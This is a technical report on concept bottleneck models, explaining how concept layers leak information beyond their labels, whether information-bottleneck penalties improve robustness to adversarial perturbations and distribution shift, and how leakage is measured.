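# Penalising the information that concept layers keep about the input: effects on robustness and accuracy

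## What is a concept layer, and what unwanted detail can it carry?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that works in two stages. First it estimates properties that people have words for, such as "has a red wing". Then it predicts its answer, such as a bird's species, from those estimates alone. The properties are the concepts, and the part of the network that holds the estimates is the concept layer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the design its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and trace the idea to face and animal recognition systems from 2009.

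A concept layer is attractive because it lets people oversee the model. A radiologist who doubts a predicted arthritis grade, for example, can check whether the model detected a bone spur, overrule that estimate and watch the grade change. But this only works if the "bone spur" value reflects only bone spurs. Trained networks often also encode hints about other concepts, the image background or the answer itself in that value. Researchers call this leakage, and some newer training methods penalise it. Whether the penalty makes a model harder to mislead, and how much accuracy the model loses, depends on what the extra information is and who can use it.

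### From photograph to species

For a photograph of a red-winged bird, the input x is the grid of pixel values. An image network turns x into a long list of numbers, the features h, which have no agreed meaning individually. Another layer turns h into k scores, one per concept, which make up the concept representation ĉ. A function f then turns ĉ into a predicted species ŷ. The steps from x to ĉ together form a function g, so the whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)).

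People supply two true labels for each training example: c, a list of zeros and ones that marks which concepts apply, and y, the species. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, k is 112 and f is a single linear layer that computes a separate weighted sum of the concept scores for each species. The model predicts the species with the largest sum.

A concept score can be a logit, a soft value or a hard value. The network first computes the logit, which can be any real number. A sigmoid function then converts it to a soft value between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability that the concept is present. Rounding the soft value at 0.5 gives a hard value, 0 or 1.

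There are three standard ways to train the two halves. The concept loss, L_c, grows with the gap between ĉ and c, and the task loss, L_y, grows with the gap between ŷ and y.

- Independent training fits g by minimising L_c(g(x), c) and separately fits f on the true labels by minimising L_y(f(c), y). Predicted scores reach f only at test time.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f on the outputs of g by minimising L_y(f(g(x)), y).
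- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_c(g(x), c). The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts. As λ approaches 0, the result is an ordinary end-to-end network.

Six years on, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) lists the same three training regimes. The choice between them affected species error more than concept error in the bird experiments of Koh and colleagues. The independent model got 24.0% of species wrong, the sequential model 24.3% and the joint model 19.9%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. The concept errors of the three concept models barely differed, at 3.4%, 3.4% and 3.1%. Sequential training lets f adapt to g, but this alone did not reduce the species error. The joint model's gain of about four points came from letting the task loss reshape the concept scores, which is a reason to ask what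 the reshaped scores contain.

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its correct value at test time. A birdwatcher who can see that the wing is red sets ĉ_j to 1, and f then recomputes the species. A logit can't be set this way because the sigmoid reaches 1 only at infinity, so Koh and colleagues set it to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept is present and to the 5th if it is absent. On knee x-rays, correcting two of ten concepts cut the typical error in the arthritis grade, which runs from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

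Some models give each concept a whole vector. In *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), the network computes two vectors per concept from h, ĉ_j⁺ for "present" and ĉ_j⁻ for "absent". It also estimates a probability p̂_j, and f receives the mixture p̂_j ĉ_j⁺ + (1 − p̂_j) ĉ_j⁻. To intervene, a user sets p̂_j to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Training includes random interventions so that f learns to respond to them. But both vectors are computed from the photograph, so f can still receive different numbers for two red-winged birds after the same correction.

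Three image collections recur in this research, and *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), which introduced AwA2, gives their sizes:

- CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 attributes.
- AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) holds 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes.
- aPY (Attribute Pascal and Yahoo) holds 15,339 images in 32 classes, from zebras to mugs, with 64 attributes.

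Koh and colleagues derived the 112 bird concepts from CUB's 312 attributes. They took a majority vote within each species, so if most photographs of crows are labelled "black wings", all crows get that label. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species. As a side effect, the species fully determines c, so a network can score perfectly on "wing colour" by recognising the species without looking at the wing in particular.

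### Counting information in bits

Information theory gives "surplus" a definition. The entropy of a variable A is H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), summed over its possible values. It measures uncertainty in bits: 1 bit for a fair coin, 2 bits for four equally likely species. The conditional entropy H(B|A) is the uncertainty about B that remains, on average, for someone who knows A. Mutual information is the difference:

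I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A)

It is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent. Conditional mutual information asks what A adds about B for someone who already knows C:

I(A;B|C) = H(B|C) − H(B|A,C)

The data processing inequality formalises the fact that copying a copy never restores detail. The network computes h from x and ĉ from h, so I(x;ĉ) ≤ I(x;h). For the same reason, ĉ can't hold more information about the species than h does. The inequality only sets an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that a narrow layer will discard any particular detail.

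For example, suppose there are four equally common species, two with red wings, and a concept layer with one score, for "red wing". Suppose also that every photograph of the same species gets the same score.

| Species | True label c | Soft score ĉ | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The species has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the true concept label c leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so I(c;y) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Knowing the soft score ĉ leaves no uncertainty, so I(ĉ;y) = 2 bits. The soft score therefore carries I(ĉ;y|c) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit about the species beyond what the label provides, and rounding the scores removes that extra bit.

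### How a score for "red wing" can name the species

Every score in the table falls on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. A person who reads "red wing: 0.83" correctly concludes that the wing is probably red, but f can use the exact value 0.83 to predict "species B". A single real-valued score can encode many such distinctions, and a layer with 112 scores can encode far more.

Joint training can produce the shading because it minimises a weighted sum of the concept and task losses. The usual concept loss for a red-winged bird is −log₂ ĉ, which is 0.14 bits at a score of 0.91 and 0.27 bits at 0.83, so lowering species B's score to 0.83 adds 0.13 bits. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept loss by λ = 0.01 in their joint bird model, which reduces that increase to about 0.001 bits. Telling A from B can lower the task loss by up to 1 bit, so training will favour the shaded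 scores whenever the network can compute them.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the concept loss requires c_j to be recoverable from ĉ_j but allows ĉ_j to contain other information. In the worst case, ĉ_j could encode the entire photograph and still meet this requirement. They call the unlabelled properties of the input nuisances, which is a bit misleading because a nuisance in this sense may be very useful for predicting y.

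Because ĉ depends on the input alone, its information about x splits cleanly into a part about the labels and a part beyond them:

I(x;ĉ) = I(c;ĉ) + I(x;ĉ|c)

In the example, 2 = 1 + 1. The two main penalties apply to different terms of this equation. The CIBM objective of Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalises the total on the left-hand side, while the MCBM objective of Almudévar and colleagues penalises only the surplus, one concept at a time.

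### How the leak came to light

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found leakage in knee x-ray models trained with one concept each. They compared each model with a "concept oracle", a predictor that receives the true value of that concept. If the concept layer carried only the concept, no model should beat its oracle. The joint models beat their oracles on all ten concepts, with errors on the arthritis grade of 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracles. A joint model with a single concept did nearly as well as one with all ten, which had an error of 0.42.

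The paper concludes that sequential and independent models, whose training does not reward encoding the target in the concept layer, perform about as well as the oracle. But in its results the sequential models beat the oracle by up to 0.09 on nine concepts and tied on the tenth, with standard deviations below 0.01, so their concept layers were also carrying some unwanted information.

Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. In both joint and independent models, the maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers concede that saliency methods may be unsuitable here, and because with species-level labels the whole bird does carry information about the wing.

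A few weeks later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) explained in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* why leakage survives without joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both are false for every remaining image, so the true labels carry no information about whether a digit is odd or even. A second network still predicted odd or even from the frozen scores with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

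A soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it contains information about the image's position as well as whether it is a 4. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The scores contain this extra information because they are continuous, even though nobody trained them to.

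A second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues left out a concept that the task needs. The target was whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the concept layer had labelled scores for only two of them. A predictor given the true labels for those two reached an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of the jointly trained model's two concept scores also predicted the missing third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75.

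Hard values remove much of the unwanted detail. On synthetic data whose concepts carry no information about the target, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found high accuracy with soft scores and roughly 0.5 with hard ones. Mahinpei and colleagues found a smaller drop. They defined 100 meaningless concepts by randomly dividing the space of digit images, and the hard labels predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy, compared with 92% for the soft scores. The 78% isn't strictly leakage, since the information is in the labels themselves, but it shows that a long list of concepts can describe the input in detail without anyone intending it.

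The missing-concept experiment points to the most common cause of leakage, an incomplete concept set. A concept set is complete when the labels alone determine the target, or formally when I(y;x|c) is close to zero. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* names two sources of leakage, an insufficient concept set and a concept predictor that is not expressive enough. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that incomplete sets are normal outside the laboratory, and that some leakage is then worth keeping.

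### Four senses of robustness

"Robust" has at least four meanings for these models, which differ in who or what exploits the unwanted detail in the concept layer. Evidence that a model is robust in one sense is not evidence that it is robust in the others.

Stability under adversarial perturbation means that an attacker cannot cause an error by making a small change to x. In the four-species example, the attacker only has to lower the score from 0.91 to 0.83 to change the prediction from species A to species B, and the concept readout still shows a red wing.

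Stability on changed data does not involve an attacker. The model learns a chance correlation from its training data, and the correlation later breaks. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting each bird species onto its own type of background and reshuffling the backgrounds at test time. The ordinary network's error rate in identifying species was then 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent CBMs and 49.6% for the sequential one. They attribute the improvement to many species sharing each concept, so that each concept appears against many backgrounds during training. They add that the benefit depends on the concepts and on the shift. The joint model has the most freedom to leak, but it did no worse here than the independent one.

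Intervening to correct a concept can worsen the model's prediction, because its second half, f, may rely on surplus information that the correction removes. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept records, so training may encode a hint about it in the tumour-grade score. A clinician who corrects the grade then overwrites the hint as well. Similarly, when Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with very little weight on the concepts, replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error.

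The remaining sense of robustness is stability when concept labels are wrong. If a concept score has spare capacity, training can fit it to an annotator's mistake through incidental details of the photograph. Such mistakes are common. A single crowdworker, not a bird expert, supplied each raw CUB label, and some marked a belly as red where others chose rufous. The majority vote removes much of this noise before training, so results on the cleaned labels are poor evidence about this kind of robustness. Wrong labels can also arrive at test time, when a person changes a concept value that was already right. Koh and colleagues call their intervention results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

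## Why might a model that keeps less information be harder to mislead?

In a concept bottleneck model, a change to the photograph can alter the predicted species only by changing ĉ. If the concept layer responds to fewer properties of the photograph, an attacker or a misleading background has fewer ways to change the prediction. This argument is older than concept models and comes from work on the information bottleneck, a training objective that rewards a model for keeping information about the target and penalises it for keeping information about the input.

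### What the objective keeps and what it penalises

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how far a signal can shrink without losing what matters. They let a second variable define what matters. For a speech recording it might be the transcript, which takes far fewer bits than the sound. Let ĉ stand for the shortened version of x, whether or not its numbers have concept names, and let y be the variable that matters. The method looks for the rule, possibly a random one, for turning x into ĉ that minimises

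I(x;ĉ) − β I(ĉ;y)

The weight β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the target can offset. At β = 0, the best rule maps every input to the same point. As β grows, the best rule keeps finer detail.

Later work on neural networks usually puts the weight β on the other term and maximises I(ĉ;y) − β I(x;ĉ), as *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) documents. From here on, β is this penalty on each bit kept about the input, so a large β means strong compression.

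Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define the ideal representation as both sufficient and minimal. It is sufficient for y if it retains everything that x reveals about y, so that I(ĉ;y) = I(x;y). It is minimal if it also has the smallest I(x;ĉ) of all sufficient representations. In the example with four equally common species, a sufficient representation needs 2 bits, and one with exactly 2 bits is minimal. Each bit about the species earns 1 for prediction and incurs a penalty of β, so for any β between 0 and 1 the best representation keeps those 2 bits and nothing else. Most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic (*To Compress or Not to Compress*, 2023), so in practice the objective trades some prediction for some compression.

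Whether a representation is minimal depends on the target. The leaking soft score in that example carries exactly 2 bits, so it is a minimal sufficient representation of the species. An information bottleneck that preserves information about y would therefore not remove this leak or stop the attack that exploits it. If the target is the concept label c, the minimal sufficient representation has 1 bit, and rounding the score to 0 or 1 produces it. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) proves more generally that if a score is minimal for one factor, then neither the other factors nor any nuisance influences the score once that factor is known.

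### How to train with the penalty

An ordinary concept layer can't use this objective directly. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that if the inputs vary continuously and the network adds no noise, I(x;ĉ) is infinite for almost every setting of the weights. The proof covers sigmoid layers, among others. Intuitively, an exact real number has infinitely many decimals, all of which depend on x. If the inputs are discrete, the information is finite but stays constant under most small changes to the weights, so its gradient is usually zero and can't guide training.

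Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, avoided both problems by adding noise. Their encoder computes a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for each number in the layer, and then draws

ĉ = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε

where ε is standard normal noise. The noise doesn't depend on the weights, so training can still adjust μ and σ by gradient descent.

The compression term needs a way to compare distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖r) is the average of log₂(p/r) over draws from p. It is zero when p and r are the same distribution and positive otherwise. Mutual information is an average of such divergences:

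I(x;ĉ) = average over x of KL(p(ĉ|x) ‖ p(ĉ))

Here p(ĉ|x) is the cloud of values that one photograph produces, and p(ĉ) is the mixture of the clouds of all possible photographs. Nobody can compute that mixture, so Alemi and colleagues replace it with a fixed distribution r(ĉ), the prior, usually a standard normal. The replacement can only raise the average:

average over x of KL(p(ĉ|x) ‖ r(ĉ)) = I(x;ĉ) + KL(p(ĉ) ‖ r(ĉ)) ≥ I(x;ĉ)

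The left-hand side is therefore an upper bound on the information, and reducing it lowers that bound. For a single score with mean 2 and spread 0.5, the divergence from the standard normal is 3.3 bits. For a score with mean 0 and spread 1, the divergence is zero. If every photograph produces that same distribution, the score contains no information about any of them.

The prediction term is easier. A second network q(y|ĉ) guesses the target from the noisy representation, and its average loss −log₂ q(y|ĉ) is never lower than H(y|ĉ). Training then minimises

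average of [ −log₂ q(y|ĉ) + β KL(p(ĉ|x) ‖ r(ĉ)) ]

This is the usual classification loss plus a price for every bit by which a photograph's cloud stands out from the prior.

The penalty can remove a great deal of information without hurting classification. On ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Alemi and colleagues reached 80.12% accuracy while keeping about 45 bits per image. With no penalty (β = 0), the same design kept over 10,000 bits and reached 78.87%. But 45 bits is more than four times the 10 bits needed to name one of 1,000 classes. On handwritten digits, where a label takes 3.3 bits, the best models had information bounds of roughly 10 to 100 bits. So even successful training leaves room for detail that the label doesn't need, although the bound may overstate how much.

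### The case for robustness

The strongest result in favour of compression is an inequality from Achille and Soatto. Let n be a nuisance that is independent of the target, such as lighting that varies in the same way for every species. If ĉ is sufficient for y, then

I(ĉ;n) ≤ I(x;ĉ) − I(x;y)

Since ĉ depends on y and n only through x, I(x;ĉ) is at least the information that ĉ holds about y and n together, which is I(ĉ;n) + I(ĉ;y|n). Because y and n are independent, I(ĉ;y|n) is at least I(ĉ;y), which equals I(x;y) by sufficiency. Subtracting I(x;y) from both sides gives I(ĉ;n) ≤ I(x;ĉ) − I(x;y).

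Suppose identifying the species takes 2 bits and the representation holds those plus another 0.5. Then at most 0.5 bits can describe lighting, camera angle and every other nuisance independent of the species. If compression removes the extra 0.5 bits, the representation holds no information about these nuisances, and changing the lighting within its natural range has no effect on ĉ. This works without listing the nuisances in advance, which helps when there are too many to list.

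In the reshuffled-background test by Koh and colleagues, however, the training backgrounds predicted the species. They therefore did not meet the independence condition in Achille and Soatto's definition of a nuisance, and the inequality gives no protection when they change.

Alemi and colleagues' intuition is that noise helps protect against deliberate attacks. Each image produces a cloud of values, so a small, idiosyncratic change to the image has to move the cloud noticeably before it can affect the prediction. They also reported better resistance to the attacks of the time, but *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) later found that the resistance had looked better than it was because the attacks were weak.

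### The InfoBERT bound

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, tried to turn the intuition into a theorem. They study language models that classify sentences, and an attacker who replaces words with close substitutes. Let x′ be the attacked version of a sentence x with n words, and let ĉᵢ be the features that the network computes from the i-th word. The theorem assumes

- that the network computes these features without noise,
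- that the features can take only finitely many values, m in all,
- and that no substitution moves a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word) by more than a distance ε.

Under these assumptions, the paper bounds the gap between the information that clean and attacked features hold about the target:

|I(y;ĉ) − I(y;ĉ′)| ≤ B₀ + B₂ m^(3/4) Σᵢ I(xᵢ;ĉᵢ)^(1/4) + B₄ m^(3/4) Σᵢ I(xᵢ′;ĉᵢ′)^(1/4)

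The bound above omits two terms that appear in the published version. These terms contain square roots of the same information, but their constants are negative under the paper's own definitions. The bound is still valid without them.

The right-hand side of the formula shrinks as the features keep less information about each word, which supports the claim that less information means less damage. Wang and colleagues use this to justify penalising I(xᵢ;ĉᵢ), but the formula provides only a very weak guarantee.

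B₀, the logarithm of the largest number of attacked versions that any one sentence can have, doesn't shrink with compression. One of the paper's tasks is to decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open another. With three possible answers, neither quantity on the left can exceed log 3, so their gap can't either. If any sentence has three permitted attacked versions, B₀ alone is at least log 3, and the theorem gives no tighter limit on the gap. B₂ is also very large in practice. It is at least 4.7 divided by the probability of the rarest input, which exceeds four million for a million equally likely sentences. The last term contains the information that the features hold about attacked sentences, which a penalty on clean sentences doesn't directly control.

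The left-hand side also has a problem. Wang and colleagues treat I(y;ĉ′) as the model's performance under attack, but mutual information measures what an ideal reader could recover from the features, and the deployed classifier is a fixed function. Suppose an attack makes every "implies" look like "contradicts" and the reverse. A reader who knew about the swap could undo it, so I(y;ĉ′) = I(y;ĉ) and the gap is zero, even though the classifier gets both kinds of sentence wrong every time.

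### Average information and worst-case attacks

The mutual information I(x;ĉ) is an average over natural inputs, whereas an attacker picks the worst image within reach, which may be one that no camera would produce. Korshunova and colleagues point out that bottleneck losses don't explicitly penalise errors on perturbed inputs. A generalisation theorem, such as the one that accompanies CIBM, doesn't cover perturbed inputs either, because it concerns new natural inputs.

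Mutual information also ignores distance. Amjad and Geiger stress that it stays the same when a one-to-one function relabels the values of ĉ. Squeezing the four species' soft scores into 0.502, 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 would preserve all 2 bits, but a much smaller change in the score would then turn one species into another. Adding noise of a fixed size helps because it makes values that are too close together hard to distinguish. But noise in the concept layer doesn't control the distances between images.

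The following example is this report's own calculation. Take inputs with d = 150,528 values, which is 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, and let each value be an independent standard normal variable. A concept score is ĉ_j = w·x + noise, where the noise has standard deviation 1 and the weight vector w has length 3. The signal w·x then has variance 9, so the score holds

I(x;ĉ_j) = ½ log₂(1 + 9) = 1.66 bits

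The formula depends only on the length of w, so it gives the same result whether the weight is all on one value or spread evenly over all of them. Suppose an attacker can change every value by up to 0.03, which is 3% of its natural standard deviation.

| | All weight on one value | Weight spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each non-zero weight | 3 | 3/√d ≈ 0.0077 |
| Information about the input | 1.66 bits | 1.66 bits |
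| Largest shift in the score | 3 × 0.03 = 0.09 | d × 0.0077 × 0.03 ≈ 35 |

When the weight is spread across many values, an attacker can move the score by 35 noise units, or 11 times its natural standard deviation, by changing every value slightly. The small contributions mostly cancel in natural images, but the attacker gives them all the same sign, so they add up. When all the weight is on one value, the shift is too small to distinguish from the noise.

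Stronger compression eventually protects the spread-out score, but it also makes the score useless. To keep the shift below one noise unit, w must shrink to a length of 0.086, which leaves the score with only 0.005 bits of information.

The example exaggerates, because neighbouring pixels in real photographs are far from independent. The mismatch in the table also depends on limiting how much the attacker can change each value. If the limit were instead on the total (Euclidean) length of the change, both scores would be equally easy to move. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2019) proposes adding a penalty on Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of ĉ changes as x moves. For the score above, Fisher information equals the squared length of w, which is 9 in both columns, so it wouldn't distinguish them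 either.

Their penalty does guard against a different failure. Photographs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose they vary along some fine pattern with a standard deviation of only 0.01. A score can extract 1.66 bits from this pattern by giving it a weight of 300, but a change of 0.03 along the pattern then shifts the score by 9 noise units. The information is the same as before, but the Fisher information is now 90,000. Pensia and colleagues prove that low Fisher information forces mutual information to be low as well. This example shows that the converse is false, since a model can be compressed and still be very sensitive to small changes in its input.

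Another response is to measure how much information a representation retains under the most damaging perturbation of the inputs, as Zhu, Zhang and Evans did in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020). They found a connection between this measure and classifier robustness, both in theory and in experiments, but acknowledge that their results are not enough to produce strongly robust models.

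### Fragile patterns that really do predict the answer

The penalty doesn't measure fragility, so compression would remove fragile details only to the extent that they are useless. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives strong evidence that fragile details are not mostly useless.

They define a feature as any function φ that turns an image into a number. For a task with two classes, y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if y·φ(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each image. Features that are useful but not robustly useful help the model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can use them to mislead it.

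To test whether such features exist in real data, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled. They picked a random new class for each small photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. They then changed the photograph slightly so that a standard network assigned it to the new class, which became its label. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". A new network trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It could hardly have learned this from the visible objects, because their labels were random.

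The faint patterns must carry real information about the class, because visible evidence can't explain the results. The changes might also have added a little of the visible, robust evidence for the new class, so a second version of the experiment made the new label depend on the old one. For example, all dogs might become "cat". Learning from the visible evidence would then lead the network to the wrong answer, but accuracy on ordinary images was still 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% in the first experiment and 64.4% in the second.

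A model can still keep fragile patterns that predict the label y under a penalty that preserves information about y, and the penalty can even lead it to keep them instead of robust ones. Suppose a robust yes-or-no cue agrees with a two-class label 90% of the time, and a fragile one agrees 95% of the time. Each takes 1 bit to keep. The robust cue provides 0.53 bits of information about the label and the fragile cue provides 0.71, so the penalty should lead a model with room for only one of them to keep the fragile one.

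In practice, a bottleneck may keep a fragile cue even when the cue adds nothing useful. Korshunova and colleagues built a toy problem in which the sign of one number always gives the label and typically takes a large change to flip. A second number, never larger than 1 in size, has the right sign 90% of the time. The ideal bottleneck would use only the reliable number. Their trained model used both, so an attacker could reduce its accuracy by shifting the unreliable one by 1. The researchers don't know why the model used both, but suggest the training procedure or the approximate objective as possible causes.

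Another result from Ilyas and colleagues supports the case for compression. They rebuilt the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an already robust network remained predictive. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, so removing the right information can make a model harder to mislead. But they needed a robust network to identify that information, and they had obtained that network by adversarial training, which trains directly on attacked images.

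Some attacks don't rely on predictive patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these attacks adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. An information penalty may do little about these either. If photographs vary along some direction with a standard deviation of 0.0001, a weight of 300 on that direction adds less than 0.001 bits of information, so the penalty barely discourages it. But a change of 0.03 along that direction shifts the score by 9 noise units.

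The effect of penalising information beyond the concept labels depends largely on whether a fragile pattern predicts the concepts or only the target. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile patterns that are entangled with robust features from dataset artefacts that are independent of them. The penalty should remove an artefact that predicts the species but none of its labelled concepts. It does not remove a faint feather texture that predicts "red wing", because that texture carries information about the label. In CUB, the species determines every concept label, so even the artefact can survive.

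## How is unwanted information in a concept layer measured?

Accuracy can't show whether a concept layer leaks. Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models on 3dshapes, a collection of computer-drawn scenes that each contain one simple solid. The models differed only in λ, the weight on the concept loss, and both predicted essentially every concept and target correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true labels, target accuracy stayed at 100% for the model with λ = 0.1 but fell to about 33% for the one with λ = 0.01, because the second half of that model depended on information in the scores other than the concepts.

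Several measures are meant to detect unwanted information directly. Some measure information about other concepts, others information about the target or a particular nuisance, and they can give conflicting results for the same layer. The four-species example shows this. Suppose species A and C have long beaks, B and D have short ones, and the layer also has a "long beak" score that is exactly 0 or 1. The "red wing" score still identifies the species.

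### Predicting one concept from another's score

In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two impurity scores. For the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), a small neural network tries to predict concept c_j from the score ĉ_i of a different concept. Its success, measured as an AUC, is π_ij(ĉ,c). The same test with the true label c_i as input gives the baseline π_ij(c,c), which is needed because some concepts really do go together, such as black wings and black tails. For k concepts,

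OIS = (2/k) √( Σ_ij [π_ij(ĉ,c) − π_ij(c,c)]² )

In the example, the true "red wing" label doesn't help predict the beak, so its AUC is 0.5. The leaking "red wing" score predicts the beak perfectly, with an AUC of 1. The "long beak" score adds no impurity, so the OIS is (2/2) × 0.5 = 0.5. If nobody has labelled beaks, there is no other concept to predict and the OIS is 0, even though the "red wing" score still identifies the species.

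The formula squares each difference, so random errors in the small networks raise the OIS instead of cancelling out. The OIS also rises when a concept score predicts another concept worse than the true label does. These effects may help explain why Parisini and colleagues found an OIS well above zero even for hard CBMs, which pass only zeros and ones to a separately trained f. The OIS also varied so much between repeated evaluations of the same model that it often couldn't distinguish a leaky model from a clean one.

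The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) measures information about a concept that is spread over a group of other concepts' scores, so it can detect combinations that a pairwise test misses. But it was also high for hard CBMs, and in the model pairs that Parisini and colleagues compared, it tended to be lower for the leakier model.

### Counting extra information about the target

Parisini and colleagues replaced prediction tests with mutual information. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) for concept i is

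CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i;y) − I(c_i;y)] / H(y))

The "red wing" score holds all 2 bits of information about the species, while the true label holds only 1, so the CTL for "red wing" is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The CTL for "long beak" is 0, so the average over the two concepts is 0.25.

Interconcept leakage (ICL) compares the information that two scores share with the information that their labels share:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i;ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i;c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

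The two scores share 1 bit of information and have entropies of 2 bits and 1 bit, while the labels share no information, so ICL is 1/√2 = 0.71. ICL is guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 only for scores with finitely many values, although the paper states that it always does. The entropy of a continuous score can be negative. For example, a score spread evenly over an interval of width 0.5 has an entropy of −1 bit.

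CTL subtracts one total from another, so gains and losses can cancel. If a score detects its concept badly and loses 0.4 bits about the target, but leaks 0.4 bits of something else, its CTL is 0. CTL also measures one score at a time, so it misses information that only a combination of scores reveals. Suppose the last digits of two scores match for one species and differ for another. Neither score alone reveals anything extra, but f receives both and can compare them.

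Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid both problems by treating the layer as a whole. They measure what all the scores add about the target for someone who already knows all the labels:

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c)

This measure would detect the matching digits. In the example, it is 1 bit if only "red wing" is labelled. If "long beak" is labelled too, the two labels together determine the species, so no information about y remains to leak and the measure is 0.

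| Measure | Only "red wing" is labelled | "Long beak" is labelled too |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle Impurity Score | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average CTL | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| ICL | no pair to compare | 0.71 |
| Conditional measure | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Every row describes the same "red wing" score. The disagreement matters because CUB, the most widely used test collection, resembles the right-hand column. In the experiments of Parisini and colleagues, a classifier given the true values of all 112 bird concepts identified the species with 100% accuracy, so H(y|c) is practically zero. The conditional measure must therefore also be close to zero, even for a layer that encodes the species in every score. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing the measure by I(x;y|c), the most that any layer could leak about the target, but this maximum is also practically zero on CUB.

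### Named nuisances and irrelevant concepts

A leak that concerns neither the target nor a labelled concept escapes all of these measures. The uncertainty reduction ratio covers this case for a nuisance n that the researcher can name and label, such as the background:

I(n;ĉ_j|c_j) / H(n|c_j)

The ratio is the share of the uncertainty about a nuisance n that the score removes when the concept label is already known. If beaks are not labelled, the "red wing" score has a ratio of 1 for beak length, and its rounded version has a ratio of 0. A low ratio for the background does not show that the ratio is also low for lighting or camera angle, and there is no complete list of the nuisances in a photograph.

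Another approach starts from concepts that shouldn't help with the task. The LEAK score of Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, ranks concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the target, weakest first. Two linear classifiers then predict the target from the first ℓ concepts, one using the predicted scores and the other the true labels. LEAK measures the advantage of the predicted scores at each ℓ, counts negative values as zero, averages over all ℓ, and rescales the result to a maximum of 1. If a model can classify birds well from the scores of the few least relevant concepts, those scores must contain more information than the labels do. But a linear classifier may miss information that a more flexible f could use.

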